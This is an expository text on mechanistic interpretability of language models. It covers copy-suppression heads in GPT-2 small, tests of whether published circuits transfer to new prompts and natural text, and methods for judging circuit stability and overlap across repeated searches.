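Wang and colleagues found that a few heads in the indirect-object circuit lowered the score of the correct name. Other researchers had given models repeated sequences of random tokens and found heads that lowered the score of the token that should come next. On these narrow tasks, such "negative heads" seem only to make the model's predictions worse.

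McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Copy Suppression*, proposed that both kinds of head use the same mechanism. It has three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they favour "love".
2. The negative head detects this prediction and attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

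Suppressing a copied word often helps in ordinary text, but it lowers the score in the indirect-object task because the copied name is the right answer.

McDougall and colleagues tested this on head 10.7 of GPT-2 small. They ran the model on OpenWebText and found the tokens where the head reduced the loss most. The top 5 percent accounted for half of the head's total reduction in loss. In a sample of these, 80 percent fitted the three steps. A case counted as fitting if the same token from the passage was among the model's top ten predictions just before the head, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

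They also examined the head's weights, which are the same for every text. One part determines what the head writes after attending to a token. For 84.7 percent of the tokens in the vocabulary, the attended token is among the ten that the head lowers most. On OpenWebText, the figure was 78.2 percent for cases where the head gave a token more than 10 percent of its attention. Many of the exceptions were function words, such as "of" and "the".

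Another part of the weights determines where the head attends. When McDougall and colleagues fed in a prediction of each token in the vocabulary, the head's best match was that same token 95.7 percent of the time. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to encode tokens and to produce logits, so the head could have been just matching identical tokens, but the pattern was much less consistent when they fed in the token itself. They cautioned that this idealized test does not fully capture what determines where the head attends in practice.

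### What the 76.9 percent measures

To find out how much of the head's effect this mechanism explains, McDougall and colleagues designed an ablation that removes everything else the head does. A head's output is a sum of contributions from the tokens it attends to. The ablation restricts this sum in two ways:

- It keeps the contributions from only the 5 percent of tokens in the passage that the model most strongly predicts will come next, and replaces the rest with averages.
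- Within each contribution it keeps, it removes everything except the part that lowers the logit of the attended token.

They then compared the model's predictions on OpenWebText with and without this ablation:

effect explained = 1 − D_restricted / D_mean

D_restricted is the average KL divergence between the intact model's predictions and its predictions when the head is restricted to copy suppression. D_mean is the average divergence when the head's direct contribution to the output is replaced with its average. The result was 76.9 percent. For example, if D_mean were 0.0100, D_restricted would be 0.0023.

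Restricting only which tokens contribute gave a score of 95.2 percent, while restricting only what the head writes gave 81.1 percent, so more of the unexplained effect comes from what the head writes. Part of this may be because the head also suppresses related words. In 42 percent of the cases examined, the attended token was among the ten tokens the head suppressed most, but was not the most suppressed. In 90 percent of these cases, the most suppressed token was closely related to the attended one, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons".

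Copy suppression explained the head's effect best in the 1 percent of tokens where replacing the head's output with its average changed the predictions most. It explained 88.1 percent of the effect on those tokens.

The 76.9 percent covers only the head's direct effect on the model's output, not its effects through later components. This seems reasonable for head 10.7, because ablating its direct path raised the average loss by 0.0102, while ablating all its indirect paths raised it by 0.0016. The description also doesn't predict how strongly the head will suppress a word in a given passage, because the ablation keeps the head's real attention weights.

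The result also depends on the metric. The restricted head kept 82 percent of the effect as measured by the average change in loss, but 45 percent when McDougall and colleagues ignored the sign of each change. The head raised the loss at almost as many tokens as it lowered it, and the restricted version reproduced the net benefit better than the individual effects. One reason is that the ablation discards small changes to the logits of unlikely tokens. If such a token comes next, the change affects the loss but hardly affects the KL divergence.

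Heads with other roles also score above zero. When McDougall and colleagues applied these restrictions to other heads in the last three layers, many scores were above 50 percent, although none did as well as head 10.7 under the full ablation. The gap between head 10.7 and these other heads is better evidence for copy suppression than the 76.9 percent alone.

Even with these limits, this is stronger evidence for a component's main role than most circuits have, because it comes from an intervention on text like the training data. Across several families of small models, heads that suppressed names in the indirect-object task also tended to suppress repeated sequences, so a researcher who studied only one of these tasks would probably have given the heads too narrow a label. The results transfer less clearly to the larger 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, where copy-suppressing heads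 had weaker effects.

### How other components hide an ablation

Copy suppression also helps explain why ablating an important component sometimes changes little. If a researcher removes the heads that copy the correct name in the indirect-object task, the negative heads have less to suppress, so they lower the name's logit less and make up for part of the loss. McDougall and colleagues added up the changes in every later component's effect on the logit difference and found that two negative heads accounted for 39 percent of the total compensation.

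Other heads act as backups, which can also copy a name but attend to it less when the main heads have already copied it. When the main heads are removed, the backups attend to the name more and raise its logit. McDougall and colleagues found evidence that both kinds of compensation depend on more than the predicted token, so their account is incomplete.

In the quotation circuit, the researcher can look for compensation by ablating A twice. The first time, they let all later components respond normally. The second time, they hold every later component outside the proposed path from A to B at its activation from the intact run. If B falls only the second time, A normally contributes to B and other components make up for its absence. If B falls in neither run, A probably doesn't contribute at these positions. Holding activations fixed can create combinations that never occur in the model, so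 the result is worth confirming by ablating A together with the suspected backups.

### The indirect-object circuit on new prompts

Other studies keep a published circuit or a simplified model fixed and change the input. Those described next are from 2024 and used GPT-2 small or even smaller transformers, so they are early evidence about how explanations transfer. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* later tested a circuit on random web text, which none of these studies did.

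In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the indirect-object circuit on prompts that its published description can't handle. According to that description, the circuit removes the repeated name and outputs the other one. They added a short statement containing the correct name, such as "Mary was happy", before John gives the drink, so both names occurred twice. In another version, they added a second such statement, so "Mary" occurred three times. They used 200 prompts of each kind.

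| Prompts | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, circuit alone | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" occurs twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" occurs three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The model did worse as the prompts became more ambiguous, while the circuit continued to do well. A circuit should reproduce the model's behaviour, so a ratio of 2.59 is a serious failure. Someone who looked only at the circuit's score might miss this and think the circuit had transferred perfectly.

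The circuit's success was a side effect of the ablation. The original prompts don't contain a second "Mary", and the published circuit includes a path to the heads that detect repetition from the second "John" but not from the second "Mary". To test the circuit alone, Nainani and colleagues replaced the activations on every path outside it with averages, so those heads detected only the repetition of "John". In the intact model, one of the heads that suppress repeated names attended about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the isolated circuit, it attended more than twice as much to "John".

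Adding ten connections from the second "Mary" reduced the ratio from 1.29 to 0.77. For prompts with three occurrences of "Mary", adding twenty connections reduced it from 2.59 to 0.78. Neither change required any new heads. Nainani and colleagues concluded that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well. This is fair for its 26 heads, but with only its original connections, the circuit did not reproduce the model's behavior.

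The model's output on the new prompts also depended on word order, which the original description does not mention. When "Mary" occurred twice, the model's average logit difference was 2.83 if "Mary" was the first name in the sentence and 1.20 if "John" was.

### Searching for the worst cases

A circuit can score well on average and still fail completely on some prompts. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tests three published circuits for such failures: the indirect-object and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small, and the docstring circuit that includes head 1.4. The paper runs each circuit on prompts from its own task, replaces the activations outside the circuit with those from a second prompt, and measures the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's.

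The original tests of these circuits closely matched the main and replacement prompts. For the indirect-object task, both prompts had the same place and object. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso first allowed any pairing of main and replacement prompts, then repeated the test with matched pairs, using a million pairs each time.

| Circuit | Any pairing: average | Any pairing: 99.9th percentile | Matched pairs: average | Matched pairs: 99.9th percentile |
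|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 10.81 | 0.59 | 3.85 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 9.46 | 1.38 | 6.06 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.63 | 0.08 | 0.46 |

The prompts that caused the worst failures look ordinary. For "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", the model's top prediction was "Tiffany", but the circuit's was "them". Prompts about a kiss or a necklace did especially badly, which made uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. They didn't identify any such components, and the prompts included only eight objects. Some failures remained with matched pairs, where the circuit often confidently repeated the name it should have suppressed.

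The greater-than circuit was more reliable. Even in the ten worst cases, its top prediction was a permissible year. The largest divergences came from sentences with a late year, such as 1694, paired with a replacement prompt ending in 01. Few years can follow 1694 in the same century, while almost any can follow 1601.

For the indirect-object circuit, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso changed the average divergence almost ninefold by changing only how they paired the prompts. They defend the free pairing because, in the published description, neither the place nor the object affects how the model chooses a name, so replacing information about them should do no harm. However, the KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, so it also penalizes changes in the probabilities of words such as "her" and "the", which the circuit description doesn't try to explain. A researcher who compared matched templates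 with unmatched natural text could easily mistake the effect of the replacements for a failure of the circuit to transfer.

The worst-case approach would work on The Pile too. The researcher could rank eligible positions by the divergence between the circuit and the model, then read the worst examples to see whether they share a kind of text. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated that a researcher needs 1,282 independent samples to be 95 percent sure that the 96th percentile of a sample is no lower than the true 95th percentile. They note that the million free pairings don't count as a million independent samples because the pairings came from just 1,000 prompts of each kind.

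### Simplifications that fail on unfamiliar text

Explaining a circuit usually involves simplifying its components, for example by describing a head in terms of a few features. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether such simplifications still hold when the input changes. They trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of brackets, nested up to ten deep. The models had to predict closing brackets, which required tracking which bracket was still open.

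Friedman and colleagues then simplified the attention head in the second layer. A head computes where to attend by comparing a vector for the current token with vectors for the earlier ones. They kept only the few directions in which these vectors varied most on the training text. With four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on strings with familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model's predictions often differed from the original's.

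The directions that mattered in familiar strings captured rough information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even. The original model also used finer distinctions, but these varied less on the training text, so the simplification removed them.

Another simplification made the head attend only to its highest-scoring token. This simplification did not depend on any text, and it matched the original well even on new arrangements. But it was slightly more accurate than the original on strings nested more deeply than any in training, so a researcher who relied on it would overestimate how well the model handles deep nesting.

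A similar problem occurred with real code. Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer models on Java functions and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go, simplifying one head at a time. Agreement between the simplified and original models was consistently lower in the new languages, but not on Java functions with deeper nesting. The largest failure involved words that had appeared earlier in the function. Simplifying one head, which seemed to be an induction head, reduced agreement on these words to 75 percent in Java and to as little as 61 percent in the other languages.

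The same could happen to a simplification based on templates. If a researcher keeps only the directions in which A's inputs vary on short quotations, the simplification may omit directions that A needs for nested quotations. Including natural text when choosing the directions should help, but Friedman and colleagues warn that directions with little variation can still be important.

### Comparing circuits with random ones

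A drop in faithfulness on natural text is hard to interpret unless we know how good the circuit was on its original task. Shi and colleagues tested six circuits on their original tasks. Two were in transformers compiled from programs, so the correct circuits were known. The other four, an induction circuit and the indirect-object, greater-than and docstring circuits, came from trained models.

They began with three strict tests. The first checks whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt. The independence test checks whether the performance that remains after removing the circuit still varies with the full model's. The minimality test checks whether the circuit contains connections that matter no more than random ones added to it.

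The compiled circuits behaved as expected. None of the four circuits from trained models passed the equality test. The induction circuit passed the other two tests, and the docstring circuit passed only the minimality test. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits failed all three. Removing about 20 percent of the connections from the indirect-object circuit, or half of those from the greater-than circuit, had little effect on their faithfulness.

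Passing the equality test would be weaker evidence than failing it, because the test treats the circuit and the model as equal, within a small tolerance, unless the data show otherwise. A small sample therefore makes the test easier to pass. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their tests miss real differences.

They also compared each circuit with 100 random ones of various sizes. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's connections, so they are clearly not arbitrary, even though they fall short of the ideal. A researcher could make the same comparison on The Pile. For example, the quotation circuit's faithfulness might fall from 0.90 on the templates to 0.67 on The Pile. If the faithfulness of random circuits of the same size also fell, from 0.30 to 0.05, the quotation circuit's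 advantage over them would be about the same on both (0.60 on the templates and 0.62 on The Pile).

### Why matching outputs can't identify the circuit

A circuit can match the model's outputs perfectly and still be the wrong explanation, because another circuit may match them equally well. In 2026, researchers demonstrated this with a network small enough to check every possible circuit. The network had two inputs and learned to output 1 if exactly one of them was 1. Several of its circuits gave the right answer for all four pairs of inputs, and many of these were not simply larger versions of others.

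The researchers first tried to separate the two best candidates by adding noise to the inputs. Both circuits began to disagree with the full network, but neither was clearly better. One seemed to follow the network's logits less closely at one input, yet it agreed with the network's final answers more often. Extreme inputs, such as 0 and 10 instead of 0 and 1, didn't separate the two either. When they trained the network again without noise, one circuit handled noise better and another handled extreme inputs better.

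Testing more inputs can rule out some circuits, but there are always untested inputs on which the remaining circuits might differ. Two circuits could even give the same output for every input but compute it differently.

The researchers then changed individual neurons and compared the effects in each circuit with those in the full network. When they set neurons shared by a circuit and the network to values within their normal range, one candidate followed the network slightly more closely. Extreme values did not help distinguish the candidates, because they pushed the neurons to their limits and most candidates passed. Setting neurons outside the circuits to values within their normal range had little effect, so both candidates passed that test, but every candidate failed when the values were extreme. The interventions favoured one circuit, but the researchers did not consider the difference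 large enough to be sure.

The quotation circuit raises the same problem, because B could depend on A or only on C, the earlier feature that might drive both. Both explanations could correctly predict every closing mark in The Pile, but they predict different results if A changes while C stays the same. To test this, the researcher can replace A's activation at eligible positions in The Pile with other values it takes in natural text. If B changes accordingly, and changes much less when the researcher does the same to comparable features that also fire inside quotations, then B doesn't depend only on C. If B doesn't change, even when the researcher prevents backup components from responding, then C is the more likely cause.

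## Finding the circuit again on different text

The interventions above start with the circuit found on the templates and test it on The Pile. A researcher can instead repeat the whole search from scratch on passages from The Pile and compare the two circuits. This tests the rediscovery claim, and it can turn up components that the model didn't need for the templates. But two searches seldom return exactly the same circuit even on the same kind of text, so the researcher has to find out how much of the difference comes from the search itself.

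### Overlap and transfer

The usual measure of overlap between two circuits is again Jaccard similarity, this time the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either:

J = |C₁ ∩ C₂| / |C₁ ∪ C₂|

The components can be heads, features or edges. Suppose the search on the templates returns 40 edges, the search on The Pile returns 50, and 30 are in both. The two circuits contain 60 different edges in total, so the overlap is 30/60, or 0.5.

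Circuit size affects the overlap. If the search on text from The Pile found 80 edges, including all 40 from the template circuit, the overlap would also be 0.5. Larger circuits overlap more by chance. Two circuits that each contain a fraction k of the model's edges, chosen at random, have an overlap of about k / (2 − k), which is 0.05 when k is 10 percent and 0.54 when k is 70 percent. Reporting both circuits' sizes and the number of shared edges lets readers take this into account.

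Overlap compares lists of parts, not what the parts do. A transfer matrix covers the second question by scoring every circuit on every corpus. In this invented example, the score is the share of eligible positions at which the circuit alone makes the same top prediction as the full model:

| Circuit found on | Score on the templates | Score on The Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| The Pile | 0.94 | 0.90 |

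Scores are safest to compare within a column, where both circuits are tested on the same text. On The Pile, the template circuit scores 0.70 and the Pile circuit scores 0.90, so the template circuit probably lacks something, unless the Pile circuit does better only because it is much larger. The template circuit's drop from 0.95 to 0.70 would not show this by itself, because any circuit might have trouble reproducing the model on The Pile.

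### How much repeated searches differ

Many search methods score each edge's importance on each prompt, combine the scores across prompts, and keep the highest-scoring edges. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, examined how much the result depends on the choice of prompts. They used EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which uses the output's sensitivity to small changes to estimate the effect of patching each edge. This is much faster than patching edges one at a time. They applied it to GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on the indirect-object task, the greater-than task and subject–verb agreement.

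An edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt even when it is measured exactly. When Méloux and colleagues patched every edge separately in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its average. With a simpler version of the fast method, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. An edge near the cut-off can therefore easily enter or leave the circuit when the prompts change.

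They then changed the prompts in three ways and repeated the search each time. For the bootstrap, they sampled 100 new datasets with replacement from the original prompts.

| Prompts used for each search | Average overlap between circuits | Prompts where circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples of the same prompts | 0.561 | 44% |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
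| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Oddly, reusing the same prompts gave less consistent circuits than writing new ones. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes of wording than individual edges are to sampling noise. The difference may also arise because a bootstrap sample omits about 37 percent of the prompts and repeats others, so it contains less information than a fresh sample of the same size. The averages also cover different tasks, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts.

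This affects what counts as a fair baseline. An overlap of 0.65 between the template circuit and the Pile circuit would look high next to 0.561 and low next to 0.790. A search on The Pile uses new passages, so the right comparison is the overlap between searches on separate fresh samples from a single corpus. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable if its average overlap under bootstrap resampling exceeds 0.8, a threshold their own average doesn't reach.

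The circuit also depends on the search settings. On the greater-than task, in the version of Llama trained to follow instructions, replacing activations with averages gave a circuit of 28 edges, and replacing them with activations from a paired prompt gave one of 16. All 16 edges were among the 28, so the overlap of 0.57 reflects only a difference in size. Using the paired prompt and also combining the scores by their median instead of their sum gave 10 edges, only 3 of which were among the 28. Despite these differences, each of the three circuits disagreed with the model on about a fifth of the prompts.

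The Pile has no paired prompts, so a researcher who used pairs for the templates and averages for The Pile would change both the method and the corpus. Using averages for both keeps the method the same.

### Circuits for common and rare words

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether changing only the frequency of the words in a text leads to a different circuit. Their prompts contain five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model has to predict the target, continuing "A B C D E T … A B C D E" with "T". The words have no meaningful order, so the model can only succeed by copying.

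They divided words into four bands by how often they occur in The Pile. Within each band, the most common words are about 3.5 times as frequent as the rarest. Rare words tend to be longer and are more often capitalized, so they used only lowercase words and gave every band the same mix of word lengths. This left 703 words per band. A control condition drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency in The Pile.

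They searched with a method called ACDC, which tests edges one at a time. It replaces the activation sent along an edge with its value on a corrupted prompt, where random words from the same band replace the repeated five. If this changes the model's output by less than a set threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently. They chose each model's threshold on the control condition and kept it for all the bands, so different thresholds can't explain differences between bands.

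They ran the search on five Pythia models, three times in each of the five conditions, with new words each time. This produced 75 circuits and took about 736 hours of processor time.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.016 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.013 |
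| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.019 |

In the largest model, circuits from different word-frequency bands had an overlap of only 0.366, but circuits from the same band overlapped barely more. The low overlap alone therefore doesn't show that the model copies common and rare words in different ways. The 95 percent interval for the difference between same-band and different-band overlap excludes zero in every model, so word frequency does influence which edges the search keeps, but much less than the noise between searches does.

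Circuits for rarer words were larger in every model except the smallest. They also transferred better. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands were right 92.1 percent of the time on the two more common bands, while circuits from the more common bands were right 71.7 percent of the time on the rarer ones. Both results also seemed to show specialization, but the larger circuits contained many of the smaller circuits' edges, so size alone could explain the better transfer.

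### What the extra edges do

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the differences matter by first sorting the edges by how many of the five conditions each edge appeared in. Edges found in all five form a core, and edges found in only one are specific to that condition. They then added each condition's specific edges to the core and measured how much accuracy rose on each of the five. Edges that handle rare words, for example, should mainly raise accuracy on rare words.

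In Pythia-1.4B, these edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the condition they came from and by 73.3 points on the other conditions. The same number of random edges raised it by 1 point. Across the five models, the gain on other conditions was 81 to 97 percent of the gain on the original condition. Only 1 or 2 percent of the condition-specific edges appeared in all three searches on their own condition, compared with 57 to 82 percent of the core edges.

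The core was not a complete circuit, however. In Pythia-1.4B, it had only 14 percent of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99 percent of the gap in every model except the smallest. The core is probably incomplete because a model has several routes for the same information and each search keeps only some of them. Requiring an edge to appear in every circuit then discards any route that even one search skipped.

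EAP-IG selected largely different edges than ACDC did, but its circuits also had no consistent advantage on the words used to find them.

With ACDC, a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points remained on the original condition. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to using activations from corrupted prompts, because it nearly disappeared when they used zeros instead. This is weak evidence, since zeros left the three largest models almost unable to do the task. With averages, the advantage was not statistically significant, but it was larger in those three models, at about 5 to 7 points.

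Their power analysis also shows a limit to the main result. The smallest advantage that the transfer test had an 80 percent chance of detecting was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model, so the test could have missed a weaker specialization.

They also tested whether the model represents the answer the same way for common and rare words. They took the residual stream at the last token of one prompt and put it into a prompt from another band. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first prompt's target at least 94 percent of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band. This is weaker evidence about how the model finds the answer, because in three of the five models the swap worked best at the last layer, where the stream may already contain the finished answer.

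Word frequency did affect another measurement. The models' predictions, read from the residual stream after each layer, settled later for rare words (after 78 to 90 percent of the layers) than for common words (61 to 72 percent). The transfer scores can't reflect this difference because they depend only on the final answer.

A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results. The model had to choose "is" or "are" to match a subject, with a noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb. Circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as circuits from the same band, and circuits did at most 1.9 points better on their original band. But rarer subjects did not consistently give larger circuits, and in four of the five models, circuits for common subjects now transferred better. This supports the view that the lopsided transfer in the copying task came from circuit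 size.

All these prompts are still artificial. The control condition matches The Pile in how often words occur, but not in word order or anything that depends on it, such as grammar or topic. The study therefore isolates one difference between synthetic and natural text, word frequency, and finds that it matters little for copying. A search on real passages would change many other things at once.

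### A task with two real mechanisms

As a positive control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue at the start of each prompt. One rule was to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it. The other was to ignore the rest of the prompt and give an answer memorized during training.

Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads in the last three layers damaged copying but not memorized answers, and ablating the MLPs in those layers did the reverse. The researchers therefore knew before they searched for circuits that the two rules depended on different components in these six models.

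| | Copying common and rare words, Pythia-1.4B | Two rules, small transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap, same condition | 0.385 | 0.789 |
| Overlap, different conditions | 0.366 | 0.211 |
| Gain on other conditions, relative to the original | 97% | −6% |

Circuits for different rules overlapped only a little more than the 0.141 expected from their sizes. The edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. An overlap of 0.366 could easily have been mistaken for a sign of two mechanisms if the search had not been repeated on the same condition for comparison. The two rules were easy to tell apart because they used such different components. Two mechanisms in a large model may share most of their parts, and the experiment doesn't show whether the method would separate them.

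### Scoring components or connections

The transfer matrix also depends on what counts as part of the circuit. Edge-level scoring keeps only the connections that the search selected. Source-level scoring keeps every outgoing connection from any component with at least one selected connection, so information can also flow through connections that the search rejected.

When Bayat Makou and colleagues scored the core at the source level instead of the edge level, its accuracy rose by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M and by 85 points in Pythia-1.4B. An incomplete circuit could therefore seem to work on both the templates and The Pile because unselected connections contributed much of its accuracy. The indirect-object circuit also had the right heads for a second "Mary" but lacked some of the connections.

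Edge-level scoring also misses differences in token position. In this study, each edge was either kept at every position or removed from all of them, so two conditions could use the same edge at different positions without lowering the overlap.

### Keeping what repeated searches agree on

Because a single search can't separate stable edges from accidental ones, Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three and keeping the edges that most of them select. For models with a billion or more parameters, they recommend at least five. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, use a similar vote to obtain a mathematical guarantee:

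1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability p, and run the search on the rest.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times, and count how often the search selects each component.
3. Include a component if the search selects it in more than a share τ of the runs, and exclude it if the search omits it in more than that share. Otherwise, mark it as undecided and leave it out of the circuit.

The 1,000 runs only estimate these shares, so the method uses cautious estimates that hold with 99.9 percent confidence. The guarantee covers any combination of up to r additions, removals and replacements of examples, where r is

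log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

If r examples are changed, the random deletions remove all of them with probability pʳ, and the search then runs on the same data as before. The changes can therefore shift a component's share of the votes by at most 1 − pʳ. A component with a share above τ keeps its majority as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least 0.5, and solving this for r gives the formula.

For image models, Anani and colleagues normally used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives r = 1, so the guarantee covers a change to a single image. That change could still lower the vote for a component from 95 to 55 percent. The component would keep its majority, but this argument doesn't rule out that someone who repeated the whole procedure on the changed dataset would mark it as undecided. Raising p to 0.99 gives r = 59, the largest value they report, but the dataset must then be big enough for the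 search to work on 1 percent of it.

Moving from templates to The Pile replaces every example, so the guarantee doesn't apply. But Anani and colleagues tested larger changes experimentally. They found circuits for recognizing particular object classes on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, then searched again on four collections with different kinds of images. Certified circuits generally overlapped more with their ImageNet originals than ordinary circuits did. The improvement was largest on the two collections where the full model was least accurate. On another collection, overlap varied widely between classes for both kinds of circuit.

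These results favour voting over a single search, but they don't show how much the change of images mattered, because there is no baseline from searches on separate sets of ImageNet photographs of the same object. The researchers also compared overlap at the circuit size where certified circuits had their greatest advantage in accuracy.

The accuracy figures also need careful interpretation. On one of the new collections, the full model was right 7 percent of the time and the certified circuits 94 percent. But each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100 percent. A circuit that does so much better than the model is also unfaithful to it. GPT-2 small was itself almost always right, and its certified circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary ones on the original kinds of prompts with 38 to 75 percent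 fewer edges. This is better evidence that the unstable edges were unnecessary.

### Shared components that carry different information

High overlap can mislead too, because the same head can receive different information on different text. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences by tracing a separate circuit for each prompt. Their method starts with a head that attends from one token to another. It splits the residual stream into what each earlier component wrote along each of the directions the head uses to decide where to attend. It then removes these contributions one at a time, largest effect first, until the head no longer attends to that token. The removed contributions are called signals. Repeating these steps backwards from the output gives a circuit whose edges specify both a component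 and the direction it writes in.

On the indirect-object task, these circuits fell into distinct clusters, which depended on the order of the names in GPT-2 small and on smaller wording changes in Pythia-160M. Heads received systematically different signals in different clusters, which Franco and colleagues interpret as different ways of identifying the right name. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-2 small's preference for "Mary" depended on which name came first. A search that averages over both orders would merge the two circuits into one.

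A similar pattern appeared when the task was given in four languages. The circuits reused the same components, but the signals were often specific to one language, and more closely related languages had more similar circuits. Comparing only the components would not have revealed most of this.

However, different signals don't prove that the mechanisms differ. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that the study did not test whether a circuit from one cluster works on prompts from another. The method also traces only what makes heads attend where they do, so it leaves out part of what happens to the information they copy.

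The labels for these signals come from natural text. Franco and colleagues searched a sample of The Pile for the pairs of tokens where each signal was strongest, then asked a language model to describe what the pairs had in common. The descriptions fitted those pairs better than random ones for 63 percent of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50 percent in Pythia-160M and 31 percent in Gemma-2 2B. Since the signals came from template prompts, a researcher should also check that each description fits the templates.

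Suppose searches on both the templates and The Pile identify the same head as the one that finds the opening quotation mark. The head might respond to the mark itself on the templates, but to signs that a character has started speaking in The Pile. To test this, the researcher can record the head's input at the opening mark in a template sentence and patch it into the corresponding position in a Pile passage. If the head still finds the opening mark, the information is probably interchangeable. If it doesn't, the researcher should try the same swap between two Pile passages, because patching between any two passages could disrupt the head.
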